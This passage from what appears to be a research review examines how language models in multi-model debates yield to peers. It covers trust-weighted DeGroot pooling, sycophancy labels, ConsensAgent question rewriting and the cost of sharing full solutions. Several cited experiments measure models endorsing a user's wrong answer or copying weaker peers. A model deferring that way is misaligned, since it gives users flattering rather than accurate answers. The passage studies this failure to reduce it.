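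None of these studies changes only the strongest model's susceptibility while holding its accuracy fixed, so a loss of accuracy in a mixed team could come from the strongest model yielding to its peers, from weaker models copying one another, or from giving unequal models equal votes. An experimenter could separate these causes by recording one set of first answers, starting every debate from them, and varying only the strongest model's instructions about when to yield. The protocol for estimating susceptibility would show whether the instructions worked, and asking the model to reconsider its answers without seeing its peers' answers would show whether the instructions had also changed its accuracy.

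The studies also don't have different models exchange forecasts, which is where the averaging theory would apply most directly. The benchmark answers are either right or wrong, and among these experiments only the ranking exercises let members settle on an answer between their own. If models of known and unequal accuracy exchanged probabilities for future events, researchers could estimate each model's susceptibility on one set of events, use it to predict the squared error of the group's average on another set, and compare that prediction with the actual error.

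## Keeping the accurate model's influence

An accurate model keeps its influence if it yields less, if its peers yield more, or if a program combines the answers without letting the models sway one another. Hussain and Nielbo found that instructions to stand firm mostly make models more resistant to wrong answers at the expense of receptivity to correct ones. Other methods add information about which models are accurate, change the question, or limit what the models see.

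### Trust scores from known answers

Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Collective Prediction*, use the DeGroot model to combine predictions. They assume several owners, each with a statistical model trained on private data. To predict a new case:

1. Each owner finds the N cases in its own data that most resemble the new one.
2. It gets every model's predictions for those cases and calculates each model's mean squared error (MSE).
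3. Owner i gives model j a trust score τᵢⱼ = (1/MSEᵢⱼ) / Σₖ(1/MSEᵢₖ). It scores its own model in the same way.
4. A program replaces each model's prediction for the new case with the trust-weighted average of all the predictions, and repeats this until they agree.

The trust scores are the weights in W, so a model's susceptibility is the trust its owner gives to the other models. Models A and B from the earlier examples have error variances of 1 and 2. If both owners measure these correctly, each gives two thirds of its trust to A and one third to B. A's susceptibility is then 1/3 and B's is 2/3, which produces the best possible average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, each model's influence becomes inversely proportional to its mean squared error.

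Nobody has to know in advance which model is better, but the owners need similar cases with known answers. They can also misjudge their own models, because a model's error on its training data is usually lower than its error on new cases. If B's owner measures B's error as 0.5 instead of 2, both susceptibilities are 1/3 and the result is no better than a plain average. If both owners underestimate their own model's error by half, the mistakes nearly cancel.

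Across 15 combinations of dataset and model type, the squared error of a plain average was 0.1% to 96% higher than that of DeGroot pooling, with a median of 4%. The researchers also tried weighting models by their accuracy on a separate set of known answers. Weighting by overall accuracy was hardly better than equal weighting, but weighting by accuracy in similar cases did about as well as DeGroot pooling. So most of the gain comes from knowing which model is accurate on which kind of case. The test favoured case-specific weighting, because the researchers had partly sorted the training data so that the models would specialise. When the models differed only in overall quality, pooling almost matched the best model.

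In a simulated example, repeating step 4 reduced the error to one twentieth of what it was when the owners' trust scores were averaged only once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. A plausible one is that repetition gives more weight to the scores of owners whose models are trusted, and these owners tend to have more data near the new case.

For language models, practice questions can replace private data. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses them to set weights, and warns that the weights may not carry over if the practice questions differ from the real ones. For votes, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that log-odds weights corrected for the number of options are optimal when the models' accuracies are known. Ferreira and colleagues' accuracy-weighted votes are a practical example.

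A program does the pooling, so language models' poor averaging matters little. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) likewise applies trust weights to numerical confidence scores instead of assuming that the models' answers follow a linear rule.

Models can also judge for themselves which peers to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models used past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers. Most succeeded over 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On the harder GPQA, two small Qwen3 models succeeded only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These mistakes matter because small models have the most to gain from following the right peer.

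### The best susceptibilities

A member's influence vᵢ is proportional to cᵢ/sᵢ, its centrality divided by its susceptibility. Influence should be proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the member's error variance, so susceptibility should be proportional to cᵢσᵢ². *Continuous-Time Distributed Learning for Collective Wisdom Maximization* (Baković, Como and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a version of the model in which opinions change continuously.

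In their six-member example, the most central member has a centrality of 1/4 and an error variance of 1.2. Three others have a centrality of 1/8 and an error variance of 1, so the central member should be 2.4 times as susceptible as those three. With the best susceptibilities, the group's error variance is 0.177, compared with 0.199 if all six are equally susceptible. But a plain average of the first answers gives 0.178, so nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting for the members' unequal centrality.

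Baković and colleagues also give a rule by which members can find these values without a central planner. Each member knows the centrality, error variance and current susceptibility of a few others. It calculates the error variance that an exchange would give if it involved only those members and itself, and gradually changes its own susceptibility to reduce that number. The proof uses the quantity

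yᵢ = cᵢσᵢ² / sᵢ

Under the rule, each member's y moves towards those of the members it has information about, until all the y values are equal. Each susceptibility is then proportional to cᵢσᵢ². This works from any positive starting values, provided that information can travel from every member to every other, directly or through other members.

The rule requires accurate error variances and assumes uncorrelated errors. If B reports an error variance of 0.5 instead of 2 and A uses that figure, B gets two thirds of the influence and the pair's error variance rises to 1.0. The same misjudgment did less harm in DeGroot pooling, where A's owner checked B's accuracy independently.

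Members can reach the best average even if each adjusts only to improve its own final answer. In *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025), each member chooses the self-weight that minimises its own final error, given the others' choices. If no member is completely immovable, all members end with the same answer, so they all benefit from making it as accurate as possible. When randomly chosen members adjust one at a time, the group reaches the optimum from any starting point. The earlier example, where A's revision helped A but hurt the average, differs because B never moved and the exchange ended after one round.

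Equally accurate members can get stuck for a while in a state where none is open to influence. If two of them don't change their answers in response to each other, neither gains by becoming open to influence alone, because it would end up with the other's answer.

Both papers are theoretical, and applying them to an exchange between language models would require precise control over susceptibility. The results of Yazici and colleagues suggest that prompts stating exact weights may not provide that control.

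### Labels for deferential peers

Another approach is to tell models which of their peers tend to give in. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two Llama and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user claimed that a wrong option was the right answer to an MMLU question. Each model judged the claim "correct" or "incorrect", then saw the others' verdicts and judged again over several rounds. The majority verdict in the last round was the group's answer.

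The researchers first ranked the models on 250 other questions. The simplest ranking used each model's responses when it was alone with the user. It came in three versions:

- how often the model endorsed the user's wrong answer
- how often it did so when its own answer had been different
- the average probability it gave to endorsing the user in those cases

Two other rankings came from practice discussions. One used the final verdicts, and the other added a penalty of 0.2 each time a model switched to the user's side. The prompt then labelled each peer on a four-step scale from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

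The simplest ranking worked best, raising the accuracy of the majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points compared with discussions without labels, and by 14 points on 15 new subjects. According to Kasprova and colleagues, the group's agreement with the mistaken user after discussion fell by 8.8 points. All three rankings beat random labels, so the gain didn't come only from mentioning sycophancy.

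However, the user was wrong every time, so the result is hard to generalise. Endorsing the user was always a mistake, which makes the first version of the ranking the same as the model's error rate on this task. Kasprova and colleagues say an advantage of the scores is that they don't require the right answers, but someone still has to know that the user's claims are wrong. If users were often right, the labels could lead models to distrust peers that had correctly agreed.

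Labels based on accuracy did worse, but the prompt also presented these as levels of sycophancy, so the comparison doesn't show how well models would use plain information about accuracy.

The labels seem to have changed whom the weaker models followed more than they protected the strongest model. For each peer, Kasprova and colleagues counted how often a model switched to a verdict the peer already held. With the labels, Llama 8B's share of the influence on Llama 3B fell from 21% to 10%. The two Llamas' combined share of the influence on Qwen 32B, which almost never endorsed a wrong user when asked alone, barely changed, from 42% to 41%. This measure is rough because it includes every peer that held the verdict, whether or not that peer caused the switch.

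Two things probably increased the benefit of the labels. First, models didn't see their own previous verdicts, and in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, hiding Gemma's previous answer made it much easier to sway. Second, accuracy fell during the discussion when there were no labels, so a vote on the first verdicts would have avoided part of the loss that the labels prevented.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, take the opposite approach and hide who gave each answer. They found that when identity influenced which answer a model favoured, the model favoured a peer's answer far more often than its own. Anonymity doesn't require judging accuracy, but it could make a strong model easier to sway, because it no longer knows which answer is its own.

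### Rewriting the question

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, try to reduce copying by rewriting the question during a debate. Their system, ConsensAgent, watches for three signs of trouble:

- most models keep repeating their answers without agreeing
- most models swap answers with one another
- a model adopts a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation

A specially trained version of GPT-4o then rewrites the question and the debate continues. If the models still disagree after five rounds, a formula chooses the answer using the models' stated confidence, how many models support each answer, and how consistently they have held it.

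To train the rewriter, the researchers gave GPT-4o 150 questions, along with the correct answers and the models' discussions. GPT-4o identified problems in each question and wrote three new versions. The researchers kept the version that other models answered best. Once trained, the rewriter receives only the original question.

The table shows accuracy on 100 questions per dataset, in percent. The team consists of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, and the first column gives GPT-4o's best result from three ways of using it alone:

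| Dataset | GPT-4o alone | Team without rewriting | Full ConsensAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitab (lists of books) | 63 | 63 | 80 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50 | 42 | 62 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step facts) | 64 | 54 | 60 |
| Ethics | 71 | 70 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 94 | 88 | 96 |
| TriviaQA | 59 | 43 | 77 |

The team beat GPT-4o alone on five of the six datasets with rewriting and on none without it. Pitre and colleagues report that sycophancy fell by 7% to 30%, but they attribute part of this to shorter debates, which leave fewer chances to copy.

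Much of the gain probably has little to do with susceptibility. Some rewritten questions tell models not to agree without a reason, but others supply part of the reasoning. One CLUTRR question mentions that Wayne and Johanna each have a son called Matthew and asks how Johanna is related to Wayne's father. The rewritten version states that Wayne is Johanna's husband, which is the main thing the models had to infer. The main results don't include a test of GPT-4o answering the rewritten questions alone, which would show how much of the gain comes from clearer questions rather than better debate.

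ConsensAgent works without identifying which model is accurate, but it relies heavily on the rewriter. One sample GSM8K question asks how many films a boy can still afford, and the correct answer is one. The rewriter added instructions to subtract the price of a ticket first and then count how many more he can buy, which gives zero. Every model receives a mistake of this kind, so the strong model's answer is no longer independent of the others'.

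The system can also interrupt useful influence. The copying detector can't distinguish a weak model that adopts GPT-4o's correct answer and reasoning from one that copies a mistake. Yao and colleagues similarly criticize Pitre and colleagues for treating sycophancy as purely harmful, although it can help models adopt correct answers. The final formula has the opposite weakness, because it rewards consistent answers whether they are right or wrong.

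### Independent answers first

The simplest way to protect an accurate model is not to show it the other models' answers. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested this on 11 optimisation tasks, such as finding a short route through 50 cities. A program scored each solution, and the researchers rescaled the scores from 0 to 1. The teams used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

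The table shows how much each method changed the score compared with generating solutions independently, averaged over eight tasks:

| Method | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model revises the previous one's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One model solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent solutions, then one model combines them | +0.012 | +0.016 |

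Ann and colleagues conclude that reading complete solutions makes different models converge and lose the variety that made the team useful. They call this loss the interaction tax. No method, including the one that kept the solutions independent, beat the best single-model approach overall.

The evidence for the tax is weaker than it looks in the table. In the second row, nearly all of the contrast comes from one mathematical task, the Erdős overlap problem. Without it, both averages are close to zero. The contrast for debate doesn't depend on that task, but the solutions were about as different after debate (an average distance of 0.312) as when different models worked independently (0.315). The distance fell to 0.229 only when one model combined independent solutions, the method that did best with different models.

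Criticism sometimes helped. In the knapsack task, which involves choosing valuable items within a weight limit, debates between different models produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for copies of one model. In another task, the models had to find a large set of numbers from 1 to 100 in which no three form an evenly spaced sequence. Debates between different models failed in all ten runs, while debates between copies succeeded in six. Ann and colleagues argue that criticism helps when a fault is easy to find and fix, such as an overweight knapsack. That explanation is doubtful, because in a separate test with Gemini alone, a review loop raised the rate of valid solutions from 0% to 73% on the number task but only to 47% on the knapsack task.

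Ann and colleagues recommend collecting solutions from two or three different models, ranking them with an automatic checker, and allowing criticism only when the checker can identify specific violations. They also suggest sharing scores, descriptions of methods or causes of failure instead of complete solutions, but they didn't test which of these works best.

In the DeGroot model, this amounts to setting every susceptibility to zero and giving all the influence to the solution with the highest score. Nobody has to know in advance which model is accurate, because the checker scores each solution. A poor checker can still give the wrong solution the highest score. On three of nine tasks, the methods ranked differently on the scores available during the search than on a stricter final test. Most questions that people ask language models have no such checker, so a program that keeps the answers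 independent still needs a vote or weights based on past accuracy to choose between them.
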